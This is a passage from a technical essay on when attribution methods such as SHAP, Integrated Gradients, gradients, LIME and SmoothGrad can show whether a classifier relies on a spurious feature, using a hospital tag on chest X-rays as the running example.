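This step does not depend on the form of $f$. If a trained network gives the tag a score of $s$ at this image, adding $(s/0.8)\max(0, 0.8 - t)$ to the network's output makes that score zero. The added term does not change the scores of the other features or the network's output on any image with a bright tag.

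The new score correctly compares the image with the baseline, since erasing the tag returns the output to 0.7. The mistake is using the score to infer how the output would change if the tag were slightly fainter.

### The corollary for spurious features

Applied to the engineer's hypotheses, the theorem implies that no test based on SHAP or IG scores can do better than guessing, in the worst case, at telling networks that ignore small changes to the tag from networks whose output changes by at least $\varepsilon$. Bilodeau and colleagues state this as a corollary. However, their printed formula bounds the output itself rather than the change in it, so a model that outputs 0.3 for every image counts as sensitive to the tag. A proof could then use a constant model as its example of reliance and show only that a test confuses two constant models, neither of which uses the tag.

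To repair the corollary, let the output in the one-feature example be 0 up to the input at 0.1, then rise in a straight line to $\varepsilon$ at 0.3, the edge of the range. The output now changes by $\varepsilon$ within the range. The rise contributes $0.1\varepsilon$ to the integral, and staying at $\varepsilon$ from there to the end of the baseline would add $0.7\varepsilon$. If the output instead falls with a slope of about $-3.27\varepsilon$ beyond 0.3, this cancels both contributions, so the score is 0, the same as for the constant zero model.

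The size of $\varepsilon$ does not matter, because multiplying a model by a constant leaves a score of zero at zero. Even when the output is a probability, which must stay between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon$ can be large. For example, adding 0.5 to the ramp model and setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.38 gives a predicted probability of 0.50 at the input. The probability climbs to 0.88 as the feature goes from 0.1 to 0.3, then falls to about 0.01 at the end of the baseline. The feature's score is 0, the same as for a model that always outputs 0.50.

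### How rich the class has to be

The word "rich" may suggest enormous networks, but the examples are tiny. Most modern networks use a rectified linear unit (ReLU) or something close to it. A ReLU outputs $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$. The rising model with a score of 0 is

$$f(t) = -0.2 + \max(0,\; t + 0.1) - 0.837\max(0,\; t - 0.3),$$

a network with two such units in a single hidden layer. The ramp also takes two units, and the constant model with a score of 1 takes one. In general, a piecewise linear function of one feature needs one unit for each bend, plus at most a straight line (which two units can supply), and a sum of such functions still needs only one hidden layer.

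The second assumption holds for ReLU networks with as few as two hidden layers, including when the extensions involve interactions. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proved that two hidden layers can compute any continuous piecewise linear function exactly, if the layers can be as wide as necessary. One hidden layer is not always enough, because it cannot compute the largest of three numbers. The paper by Bilodeau and colleagues cited an earlier bound under which the number of hidden layers grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, reaching 16 for a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels.

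Knowing a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how quickly the network's output can change, does not help, because any bound that allows the model to rely on the feature also allows the attributions to miss that reliance. The rising model in the example has a slope of 1 inside the range and 0.163 outside it, so a Lipschitz constant of 1 allows both this model and the constant zero model, and both score 0. The ramp is similar, with a slope of $5\varepsilon$ going up and $3.27\varepsilon$ coming down.

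Limiting how fast a model's output can change does make large scores meaningful. Suppose a one-feature model has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and is constant between −0.1 and 0.3. At any baseline value, its output can differ from $f(0.1)$ by at most the distance from that value to the range, which averages 0.325 over the baseline. A score above 0.325 therefore shows that the output changes somewhere in the range. Such scores are possible, since models that rely on the feature can score up to 0.505. But a score of zero still doesn't show that a model ignores the feature, because a reliant and a non-reliant model can both score 0. For the same reason, the sum of specificity and sensitivity still cannot exceed 1.

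### Does every summary have this problem?

An attribution method compresses a function of thousands of variables into one number per feature, so many different functions must have the same attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues anticipate the objection that this makes their result obvious.

A summary of a network can answer a question if it keeps the relevant information, so compression alone does not explain the failure. The engineer's question has a yes-or-no answer, and a single number can be enough to give it. For example, the difference between the highest and lowest output in the range discards nearly everything about the network, yet a test based on it has perfect specificity and sensitivity. Similarly, because of completeness, the sum of the scores shows without error whether this patient's predicted risk is above the baseline average.

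*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what information explanations keep about a model, without fixing a question in advance. Someone knows that a model belongs to some class, sees its prediction at one input, and then sees an explanation of that prediction. The paper calls the explanation non-trivial if it rules out at least one model that the prediction had left open. It calls the explanation informative if the remaining set of models is less complex than before, where complexity means the ability to fit random labels (Rademacher complexity). An explanation can easily be non-trivial without being informative. For example, a decision tree divides the inputs into boxes with a series of questions about single features and gives one output per box, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient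 is zero at the input excludes trees that have a boundary exactly there, and almost nothing else.

For SHAP, the result depends on the depth of the trees, which is the number of questions in a row. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP explanations are not informative for trees of unlimited depth. The scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep tree can isolate any finite set of other points in boxes small enough to contain none of the points that share a value, and can give the isolated points any labels while keeping the scores the same. SHAP explanations are informative if the depth is limited.

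Even an informative explanation can fail to answer the engineer's question, though. Limiting the depth to two rules out many trees, but it allows both of these, which have the same score and prediction for the input 0.1 and the uniform baseline. The first tree has two splits and outputs 0 below 0.2, 0.5 between 0.2 and 0.6, and −0.5 above 0.6. The two steps cancel in the average, so the score is 0, and the prediction at 0.1 is also 0. The second tree has no splits and always outputs 0, so its score and prediction are 0 too, but the first tree's output jumps by 0.5 inside the range.

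### Reading the model outside the region

The proof relies on very little that is specific to SHAP and IG. A test fails in this way whenever the attribution scores depend on the model's behaviour outside the region that the question is about, and the model class lets that behaviour vary freely enough to cancel the effect of the behaviour inside the region. The scores then mix relevant and irrelevant behaviour, and the tester cannot separate them.

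The first condition fails if we replace the uniform baseline in the one-feature example with the single value 0.2. The score is then $f(0.1) - f(0.2)$, and both points lie inside the range, so a score of 0.5 proves that the output changes within the range, whatever the model does elsewhere. If the engineer only wanted to know whether the output differs between 0.1 and 0.2, the score would always give the right answer. But a score of 0 still wouldn't show that the output is constant over the whole range, because it could rise and fall between the two points or change on either side of them. A method therefore has to stay inside the region in question and cover enough of it to detect such changes.

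The region can also be larger than a small neighbourhood, such as the whole data support. Even then, interventional SHAP may evaluate the model at combinations of feature values that never occur in the data. Günther and colleagues give an example with two features that are always equal in the data, so all the data lie on the diagonal of a square. They divide the square into a grid and consider models that are constant in each cell. To compute the first feature's score, SHAP holds that feature fixed and averages the output over the values of the second. On a ten-by-ten grid, this average covers ten cells, only one of which contains data. One can therefore adjust the scores by changing the outputs in the other nine, without changing any prediction on the data.

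Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP explanations are not informative here if the average output is known to be zero. They need this condition because, by completeness, the sum of the scores would otherwise reveal the average output on the data. That average is information about the model, but not about which feature it uses.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues use the same gap to build a model that depends on a feature whose score is zero at every point of the data support. They show that a guarantee becomes possible once the scores cover the whole extended support. They also point out that Slack and colleagues used this gap in 2020 to make an unfair algorithm look fair. In that setting, someone with a motive to exploit the gap controls how the model behaves outside the region, so a worst-case analysis is natural.

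### Where the theorem does not apply

Linear models escape because a straight line's slope outside the range is the same as its slope inside. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_j$ and baseline averages $\mu_j$, the SHAP score has a simple formula, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives:

$$\phi_j(x) = \beta_j(x_j - \mu_j).$$

In the one-feature example the baseline average is 0, so the score at 0.1 is $0.1\beta$. Suppose that a change of at least 0.05 in the output counts as reliance. The feature can move by 0.2, so a reliant model's coefficient has an absolute value of at least 0.25, and its score has an absolute value of at least 0.025. A model that ignores the feature scores 0, so a cutoff of 0.01 on the absolute score separates the two groups without error. The cutoff fails only when the input equals the baseline average, because the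 score is then 0 for every coefficient.

SHAP can do no better than guessing even on models without interactions, which seem ideal for it, if their one-feature functions can be nonlinear. In such a model, a feature's SHAP score is the value of its function at one input minus the function's average, but the engineer's question is about how the function behaves over a range of values. The proof of Theorem 3.4 uses only models of this kind.

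The theorem also covers only methods that are both complete and linear. Plain gradients are not complete and need a separate argument. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method that scores the internal parts of a language model, is neither complete nor linear. Its scores determine which parts keep their values from the original run, under a fixed budget, so only comparisons between scores matter. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing that the method computes, so the scores cannot in general sum to a change in output. The method is not linear because a part's score stays at zero when the method runs on that part alone, with no other parts competing for the budget. Linearity would then require every part of a model without interactions to score zero. The impossibility proof therefore leaves open whether such a method gives reliable answers about reliance.

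The theorem doesn't cover conditional SHAP, for a similar reason. As *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) explains, conditional SHAP can credit a feature just for helping to predict other features, which is how the unused tag got a score of 0.1 in the first section. This breaks linearity, so the formula at the start of the proof no longer holds. But it hardly makes conditional SHAP more reliable for telling whether the network uses the tag. When the features are independent, the two versions of SHAP give the same scores, so the theorem covers both.

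For SHAP and IG, the main limit of the bound is that it concerns only the worst case. If a class contained a million networks and only two of them, one reliant on the feature and one not, had the same scores, no test could do better than guessing in the worst case, even if it was right about all the others. ReLU networks contain such pairs for every possible score, but the proof does not show how often ordinary training produces them. There is no particular reason for training on X-rays to produce a network whose response to the tag bends just outside the range in the way that cancels the score. Trained networks might still come close to doing so, and Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments to test this.

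## Do gradients and other local methods escape the result?

SHAP and IG fail because their scores depend on the model's outputs far from the input, which can cancel the effect of its behaviour nearby. The plain gradient avoids this problem because it depends only on the model's behaviour right at the input. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that the gradient can be used to answer a question that SHAP and IG can't, if the question concerns a small enough neighbourhood of the input. Their argument is incomplete without a limit on how sharply the output can bend.

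### One neighbourhood for every model

Let $\Delta(f)$ be the largest change in the output of model $f$ when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ in either direction. Proposition 3.5 of the impossibility paper concerns the hypotheses

$$H_0: \Delta(f) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\delta\varepsilon, \qquad H_1: \Delta(f) > \delta\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the change in output per unit of the feature, whereas in the earlier sections it was the change in output. According to the proposition, for every $\varepsilon$ there is some $\delta$ at which a test based on the gradient has perfect specificity and sensitivity. The models need only have a gradient at the input.

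For any single model this is correct. As $\delta$ shrinks, $\Delta(f)/\delta$ approaches the steepness of the model at the input, so when $\delta$ is small enough, comparing the steepness with a cutoff of $\tfrac{3}{4}\varepsilon$ gives the right verdict. In a ReLU network, for example, the output is a straight line in the feature until the nearest bend, so any $\delta$ smaller than the distance to that bend works.

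In the proof, $\delta$ depends on the model, but the proposition requires one $\delta$ that works for the whole class. In a finite class, such as ten trained networks, one can take the smallest of the ten values. A rich class may have no smallest value, because the nearest bend can be arbitrarily close to the input. Whatever $\delta$ the engineer chooses, the class can contain a model whose output is flat up to a distance of $0.8\delta$ from the input and then rises with slope $10\varepsilon$. At the edge of the neighbourhood its output has changed by $2\delta\varepsilon$, so it satisfies $H_1$. Its gradient at the input is zero, the same as for a constant model, which satisfies $H_0$. No test based on gradients can distinguish the two models, so specificity and sensitivity again add up to at most 1.

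Bounding the model's Lipschitz constant doesn't solve this. If the bound is larger than $\varepsilon$, the model can be flat near the input and still change by more than $\delta\varepsilon$ before the edge. If the bound is $\varepsilon$ or less, no model in the class satisfies $H_1$, so there is nothing to test.

Proposition 3.6 correctly shows that tests based on SHAP or IG can't beat guessing for the same hypotheses when $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are small. Its proof takes a constant model and one with slope 1 at the input, and uses the construction behind the main theorem to give both the same scores. But the proposition assumes a class that contains every piecewise linear function with a gradient at the input. That class also contains the flat-then-rising model, so all three methods do no better than guessing in it.

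### A limit on curvature

The gradient does have an advantage if the slope can't change too quickly. Suppose that every model in the class has curvature at most $M$, meaning that when feature $j$ moves by some amount, the slope in that feature changes by at most $M$ times that amount. Write $g$ for the slope at the input. Moving the feature by $\alpha$ then changes the output by $g\alpha$, give or take $M\alpha^2/2$, so

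$$\delta|g| - \tfrac{1}{2}M\delta^2 \;\le\; \Delta(f) \;\le\; \delta|g| + \tfrac{1}{2}M\delta^2.$$

Under $H_0$, the left-hand inequality gives $|g| \le \varepsilon/2 + M\delta/2$. Under $H_1$, the right-hand one gives $|g| > \varepsilon - M\delta/2$. These ranges don't overlap as long as $\varepsilon/2 + M\delta/2 \le \varepsilon - M\delta/2$, that is, as long as

$$\delta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2M}.$$

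A test that flags the model when $|g|$ exceeds $\tfrac{3}{4}\varepsilon$ then makes no mistakes.

With $M = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta$ can be at most 0.005, which is slightly more than one grey level in an image with 256 levels scaled from 0 to 1. The test distinguishes changes in output of more than 0.0005 from changes of at most 0.00025, and both are too small to matter to most people.

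The limit on $\delta$ can't be relaxed. At $\delta = 0.006$, two models can both have slope 0.075 at the input but satisfy different hypotheses. Suppose one flattens out on either side of the input as fast as the curvature limit allows, and the other steepens as fast. Within $\delta$ of the input, the first model's output changes by at most 0.00027, which satisfies $H_0$, and the second's by at most 0.00063, which satisfies $H_1$. The gradient at the input therefore can't distinguish the two hypotheses.

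The engineer's original question is easier in one respect, because its null hypothesis is that the output doesn't change at all. If the gradient is zero, the output can change by at most $M\delta^2/2$. With $M = 10$, fading the tag by 0.2 could still change the output by 0.2. To rule out a change of 0.05, the engineer would need $M$ to be below 2.5.

Limited curvature doesn't rescue SHAP or IG. Take the one-feature setting of the last section, with the input at 0.1 and a baseline uniform between −1 and 1, and let the model be

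$$f(t) = 0.15(t - 0.1) + 0.0437(t - 0.1)^2.$$

The function's curvature is less than 0.09, its slope at the input is 0.15, and its SHAP and IG scores are zero to within rounding. (Adjusting the last coefficient slightly makes them exactly zero.) A gradient test with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ correctly flags it, while a test based on SHAP or IG can't distinguish it from a constant function.

The condition excludes most networks in use. The slope of a ReLU network jumps at every bend, so no finite $M$ applies unless the network is linear in the feature. Smooth activation functions have a finite $M$. For example, softplus replaces $\max(0, z)$ with $\log(1 + e^{\beta z})/\beta$, whose curvature is at most $\beta/4$. But large weights and several layers can make the network's curvature many times larger, so the engineer still has to bound the curvature of the finished network.

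### How much a gradient rules out

Günther and colleagues arrive at a similar condition from a different starting point. As the last section explained, they call an explanation informative if it lowers the Rademacher complexity of the models that are still possible once the prediction is known. For a class $\mathcal{F}$ and $n$ data points, this complexity is

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big(s_1 f(x_1) + \dots + s_n f(x_n)\big)\Big],$$

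where the points $x_i$ come at random from the data and each label $s_i$ is +1 or −1 by a coin toss. It measures how well the best model in the class can match random labels. If the class contains only one model, the complexity is zero, because a fixed model agrees with coin tosses only by luck.

In the simplest case, we know that a one-feature model is a line through the origin with slope between −1 and 1. For a single data point $x$ drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the best line achieves $|x|$, which averages 1/2, so $R_1$ is 1/2. Knowing the gradient leaves only one possible line, so $R_1$ falls to 0.

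Günther and colleagues call any differentiable function that stays within 0.01 of such a line noisy linear, and think of these functions as lines with tiny, steep wiggles. For them, $R_1$ is 0.52 given the prediction, and still 0.52 given the gradient as well. The gradient doesn't help because it describes only the wiggle at the input, not the line. Any function that fits the random labels can be given the required gradient by changing it only in a region around the input small enough to contain none of the data points.

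*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) gives an example of such a wiggle. Adding a sine wave of height 0.001 and frequency 1,000 to a network's loss changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope in a feature by 1. Limiting the wave's curvature reduces this effect. A wave of height $A$ and curvature at most $M$ can change the slope by at most $\sqrt{AM}$, which is 0.1 for $A = 0.001$ and $M = 10$.

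The same local alteration shows that gradients are not informative for the class of all differentiable functions with values between −1 and 1, or even for polynomials of unlimited degree. Asking for the gradient at more inputs doesn't help, since one can alter the function near each of them. Limiting the size of the gradient isn't enough either, because a function with limited slopes can still turn sharply near the input. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative when both the gradient and how fast it changes are limited, which is the curvature condition again.

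An explanation can be informative without supporting a reliable test. Gradients are informative for any finite curvature limit, but with $M = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the test above would work only for changes in the feature of up to 0.000005. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework shows only whether an explanation carries information, not how much, and they leave open which curvature limits would make gradients useful in practice. They note that other researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature.

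For noisy linear models, SHAP does better than the gradient. Suppose every model in the class stays within 0.002 of a linear function, the tag has brightness 1, and the average brightness in the baseline is 0.5. The engineer wants to know whether fading the tag by up to 0.2 changes the output by at least 0.05. If the output doesn't change at all, the tag's SHAP score is between −0.014 and 0.014. If the output changes by 0.05 or more, the score is at least 0.111 in absolute value, so a cutoff of 0.05 on the absolute score always separates the two cases. The gradient can be zero in both cases, because the model may have a tiny flat spot at the input.

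A small, rapid wiggle in the model's output can change IG's scores a lot because IG adds up slopes, whereas it barely affects SHAP, which uses only outputs. Suppose the tag's brightness $t$ and the lungs' opacity $a$ both go from 0 to 1 along IG's path. Adding $0.002\sin(1000(t - a))$ to the model changes its output by at most 0.002, but raises the tag's score by 2 and lowers the opacity's score by 2. This can't happen with a single feature, because completeness requires its score to equal the difference in output between the input and the baseline.

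### What SHAP reveals about decision trees

SHAP isn't informative for decision trees of unlimited depth, as the last section explained, or for sums of one-feature functions when each function is such a tree. For any sum of one-feature functions, SHAP returns exactly what each function contributes at the input, relative to its average. But a deep tree's contribution at one point, even together with its average, reveals almost nothing about its outputs elsewhere.

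For trees of depth at most $K$, SHAP is informative if one measures complexity with enough data points. Such a tree divides the input space into at most $2^K$ boxes, called leaves, and its output is constant in each. Günther and colleagues choose data points and labels that a tree can fit only by using every leaf, so its average output can vary little. By completeness, the SHAP scores add up to the prediction minus this average, so the average can be calculated from the scores and the prediction. Because the average can vary so little, some trees that fit both the labels and the prediction have a different average from the calculated one, and the explanation excludes them.

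That argument uses only the sum of the scores, as does the proof that SHAP is informative for functions that are constant on the cells of a known grid, when the data cover the whole grid. An engineer given only the average output, and no feature scores, would have the information both proofs use. So these positive results don't show that the tag's individual score gives any information about whether the model uses the tag.

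### Explanations that hold in a region

Instead of limiting the class of models, one can require a guarantee about how the gradient changes near the input. Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if it comes with a radius $r$ and a rate, and is guaranteed to change no faster than that rate within distance $r$ of the input. For gradients, this limits curvature only near the input. They prove that locally stable gradients are informative even for the class of all differentiable functions with bounded gradients, where ordinary gradients are not.

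Such a guarantee would let the engineer treat a near-zero score as evidence that the network does not rely on the tag locally, within the stated limits. If the developer of the pneumonia network reports that the tag's gradient is zero and changes at a rate of at most 2 within a radius of 0.1, then fading the tag by 0.1 changes the output by at most $2 \times 0.1^2/2 = 0.01$.

But the engineer has to trust the guarantee or check it. Checking gradients at a few nearby points can't establish the guarantee, because the output could bend sharply between them. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies outsiders who don't trust a model's provider but can ask for decisions and explanations, pool the answers, and look for inconsistencies. It proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries they need. Günther and colleagues, two of whom wrote that paper,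 argue that current local explanations are unsuitable for high-risk uses unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability.

Some explanations make a claim about a region. An anchor is a rule such as "opacity above 0.5 and age over 60", together with the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same label as the input. Günther and colleagues prove that an anchor is informative even for trees of unlimited depth if that share is exactly 100%, but not if it is lower. A perfect anchor that doesn't mention the tag would show that, among cases satisfying the rule, changing the tag practically never changes the label. The predicted probability could still change without crossing the threshold.

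### LIME and SmoothGrad

LIME and SmoothGrad also use a region around the input, but they summarise the model's behaviour there and don't guarantee anything about it. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight methods, including LIME, SmoothGrad, plain gradients and IG, all approximate the model with a simpler function, and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error. In the versions that Bilodeau and colleagues analyse, LIME and SmoothGrad both add Gaussian noise to the input. SmoothGrad's average gradient then equals the slope of the best linear fit, so the two methods give the same scores if LIME includes an intercept and doesn't penalise large coefficients.

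The table shows what averaging changes for five one-feature models. The input is $t = 0.1$, the range in question is −0.1 to 0.3, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Model | Largest change in output within the range | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $0.001\sin(1000(t - 0.1))$ | 0.001 | 1 | 0.00 |
| $\max(0,\; t - 0.2)$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| $5(t - 0.1)^2$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
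| $10\max(0,\; t - 0.3)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |

Averaging removes the wiggle, which has a negligible effect but a gradient score of 1. It also detects the rise that starts at 0.2 in the model that is flat at the input, which the gradient misses.

But SmoothGrad has errors of its own. The parabola changes the most of any model in the table but scores zero because its falling and rising halves cancel, so no cutoff can distinguish it from the constant model. The last model doesn't change within the range, yet it gets the highest SmoothGrad score because about 2% of the noisy copies land beyond 0.3, where the output is steep. SHAP has the same fault on a larger scale when the baseline is distant. A model with slope 1 throughout the range would need a slope of about −21 on both sides of the range to score zero.

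Drawing the noise uniformly from within the range would stop the method from using outputs outside it. But with one feature, the average slope over a range is the difference between the outputs at its two ends divided by its length, so the score would not reflect any rise and fall in between.

SmoothGrad has another problem when there are several features, because the noise alters all of them at once. Let the model be $t\,|a - 0.6|$, where $a$ is again the opacity of the lungs. For a patient with an opacity of 0.6, the output is zero whatever the tag looks like, so the model has no local reliance on the tag. SmoothGrad still gives the tag a score of 0.08, because the noisy copies have slightly different opacities. That score might be useful to someone who cares about similar patients, but it doesn't measure the model's local reliance on the tag for this patient.

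LIME's penalty on large coefficients also makes it harder to say what counts as near zero. Bilodeau and colleagues used noise with a variance of 0.1 and a penalty weight of 1 in their experiments. At these settings, a linear model with slope 1 gets a score of only 0.09 at the origin. Shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change their ranking, but it could mislead a user who compares a score with zero without knowing the factor.

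### Which output to explain

All of these methods explain a single number, and a classifier produces several. A typical network computes a number $f_i(x)$ for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}.$$

Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, which makes their gradients hard to interpret. Suppose the logit for "pneumonia" is $8t$ and the logit for "healthy" is 0. With a fully bright tag ($t = 1$), the probability of pneumonia is 0.9997 and its slope in $t$ is only 0.003, although erasing the tag would lower the probability to 0.5. The logit has a slope of 8 everywhere, which seems a good reason to explain the logit instead.

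Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit changes no probability, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels in the softmax. But the gradient of every logit changes by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything. In the example, subtracting $8t$ from both logits makes the pneumonia logit 0 for every image, while the healthy logit becomes $-8t$. The network gives the same diagnoses and depends on the tag as much as before. Yet the gradient, SHAP, IG, LIME and SmoothGrad all give the tag a score of zero for the pneumonia logit, at every input and with every baseline. Limiting the curvature doesn't help, because the added function is a straight line. Adding $5t$ to both logits of a network that ignores the tag causes the opposite mistake, giving the tag a slope of 5.

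One can avoid this problem by explaining a quantity that the shift doesn't change, such as the difference between two logits or a log probability. The gradient of $\log p_i$ is $\nabla f_i - \sum_k p_k \nabla f_k$, and adding $\nabla g$ to every logit gradient adds it to both terms, so it cancels. Networks with a single logit and a sigmoid don't have this problem, because the logit is already the log odds.

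The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine the shift $g$, and it's unclear why logit gradients in trained networks often look meaningful. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that the logits partly describe the images themselves. The softmax formula matches Bayes' rule for equally common classes if $e^{f_i(x)}$ is proportional to how likely the image $x$ is among images of class $i$. Every classifier therefore contains an implicit model of what each class looks like, and adding $g$ changes that model without changing the diagnoses.

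To test the idea, Srinivas and Fleuret trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and made the implicit model fit the images better in some networks and worse in others. They then set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's average pixel value and measured an ordinary network's accuracy on the altered images. The network was more accurate when they chose the pixels by the gradients of the better-fitting networks than by its own. They advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers. If their hypothesis is right, a logit gradient could highlight a hospital tag because tags are common in images of pneumonia, even if the predicted probability of pneumonia doesn't depend on the tag.

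## Does a near-zero average attribution show that a feature is unused?

If a network never uses the hospital tag, interventional SHAP and IG both give the tag a score of exactly zero. A nonzero score, if computed exactly, proves that the output depends on the tag for some inputs. But a zero at a single input doesn't prove that the tag is unused, because in a linear model both methods give zero to any feature whose value equals its baseline average, however large its coefficient.

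Averaging over many inputs gets rid of that particular zero, but even an average of exactly zero doesn't show that a feature is unused unless the scores cover the extended support. When they do, a nonzero average still has to be very small to be evidence that the feature doesn't matter, though scientists often treat a small average as a sign of this.

### What a non-zero score proves

Merrick and Taly (2019) prove in *The Explanation Game* that a feature the model ignores gets a SHAP score of zero with any baseline distribution. This is because the score is a weighted average of differences in output between pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the score isn't zero, at least one of those differences must be nonzero.

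The two inputs may be unrealistic because they combine feature values from the X-ray and the baseline. If the baseline is the data, a non-zero score therefore shows global reliance on the extended support, but not necessarily on the data support. It doesn't show local reliance either, since the difference may come from tag values far from the one in the image. A non-zero IG score shows that the gradient is non-zero somewhere on the line from the baseline to the input.

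This reasoning holds only for exact scores, but software usually estimates them. KernelSHAP fits a regression to a random sample of feature sets, so it can give a small non-zero score to an unused feature. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) develops tests for this sampling error. For SHAP and LIME, the tests identify the $K$ highest-ranked features correctly with a chosen probability, but they don't show that lower-ranked features are unused.

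With conditional SHAP, even an exact non-zero score doesn't prove that the model uses a feature, as the unused tag in the first section showed. Merrick and Taly give the example of a model that recommends every male applicant for a job as a mover and rejects every woman. In their data, all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, conditional SHAP gives 0.05 to his sex and 0.05 to his lifting ability, even though lifting ability is not an input to the model's decision. Interventional SHAP gives 0.10 to his sex and 0 to his lifting ability. An auditor who saw the conditional scores might conclude that the model relies on lifting ability as much as sex.

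*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) traces the error to confusing observing a value with setting it. Learning that an applicant lifts well makes it more likely that the applicant is a man, but typing "good lifter" into the program doesn't change the sex already entered. To find out how an input affects a program's output, we have to set that input and leave the others as they are, as interventional SHAP does.

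### From one score to an average

A near-zero score at one input can hide large effects that cancel. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals for a certain hour. The time of day scored only 3, compared with 47 for the temperature. But a SHAP score is an average of comparisons with individual baseline inputs, and in more than 60% of these comparisons the time of day had the largest score of any feature, positive or negative. The 95% confidence interval for its average score ran from −36 to 15 with 100 baseline inputs, and from 0.0 to 5.1 with the whole test set. The extra data made the small average more precise, but the time of day was still just as important to the prediction.

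To judge a feature across a whole dataset, scientists usually average the absolute scores:

$$\overline{\phi}_j = \mathbb{E}_x\,|\phi_j(x)|.$$

In a model without interactions, each feature's signed scores average to exactly zero if the inputs come from the baseline distribution, even if the model uses the feature. Averaging the absolute scores avoids this cancellation. For a linear model, the average absolute score is the absolute value of the coefficient times the feature's average distance from its mean, so it is zero only if the coefficient is zero or the feature never varies.

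Bhattacharjee and colleagues list ten recent scientific papers that use this measure. Bernard and colleagues (2023) used it to pick 20 of 48 routine medical measurements that predict a person's physiological age, and Wang and colleagues (2022) used it to choose 4 of 32 variables from wastewater treatment plants for closer study. Scientists often mention that one could discard the low-scoring features, but they seldom do. They mostly use the scores to decide what to study next, which is much safer.

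### Zero on all the data

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' counterexample is a function of two features, with data that lie on a ring in the plane. The first feature's SHAP score is zero at every point on the ring, so its aggregate score is also zero. Yet the function has different values at points on the ring that differ only in the first feature.

A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose the tag can be dark, grey or bright, the lungs can have low, medium or high opacity, and only four of the nine combinations occur in the data, all equally often. The table gives a model's predicted probability of pneumonia for each combination, with brackets around the predictions for combinations that never occur.

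| Opacity | Dark tag | Grey tag | Bright tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | (0) | 0.50 | (1) |
| Medium | 0.67 | (0.50) | 0.33 |
| Low | (0) | 0.50 | (1) |

At medium opacity, changing the tag from dark to bright lowers the prediction from 0.67 to 0.33. The data contain both kinds of image, so the model relies on the tag for inputs within the data support.

To score the dark tag in an image with medium opacity, SHAP measures how the output changes when the tag is added before the opacity and when it is added after. When the tag is added first, SHAP draws the opacity from the data, where medium opacity occurs half the time. The average output falls by 0.17, from 0.50 overall to 0.33 with a dark tag. When the tag is added after the opacity, the output rises by 0.17, from an average of 0.50 to 0.67. The two changes cancel, so the score is zero. For the bright tag they cancel with the signs reversed,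 and for the grey tag both changes are zero. The tag's score is zero on every image in the data.

The cancellation depends on the bracketed corners of the table, where the output responds to the tag in the opposite direction. Accuracy on the data does not constrain the model in those corners. A developer could also exploit this freedom deliberately, as Slack and colleagues did with their misleading classifiers.

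### Zero on the extended support

In the corners, the tag's score is −0.33 when the tag is dark and 0.33 when it is bright. These nonzero scores are an instance of a general result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove (Theorem 6) that a model doesn't depend on a feature anywhere on the extended support if and only if the feature's SHAP score is zero at every point there. This holds whether the baseline is the original data or the extended distribution, which draws each feature independently with the frequencies it has in the data.

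With two features, the proof takes a few lines. Let $m(t)$ be the average output when the tag has brightness $t$ and the opacity $a$ comes from the baseline. Setting the tag's score to zero in the SHAP formula gives

$$f(a,t) + m(t) = c(a),$$

where $c(a)$ collects the terms that don't involve this image's tag. Suppose the equation holds for every combination of $a$ and $t$. Averaging both sides over $a$ turns $f(a,t)$ into $m(t)$, so $2m(t)$ equals the average of $c(a)$, which is a constant. Then $m(t)$ is constant too, and $f(a,t) = c(a) - m$ depends only on the opacity. In the table above, the equation for a dark tag holds only at medium opacity, so this averaging step isn't available.

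For more features, Bhattacharjee and colleagues write the score as a difference, $\phi_j = A_jf - B_jf$. Here $A_jf$ is a weighted average of $v_S$, the average output with the features in $S$ kept, over the sets $S$ that contain the tag, and $B_jf$ is the same average over the sets without it. $B_jf$ can't depend on the tag, because each of its terms averages over tags. If the score is zero everywhere, $A_jf$ equals $B_jf$, so $A_jf$ can't depend on the tag either. It remains to show that $f$ itself can't depend on the tag.

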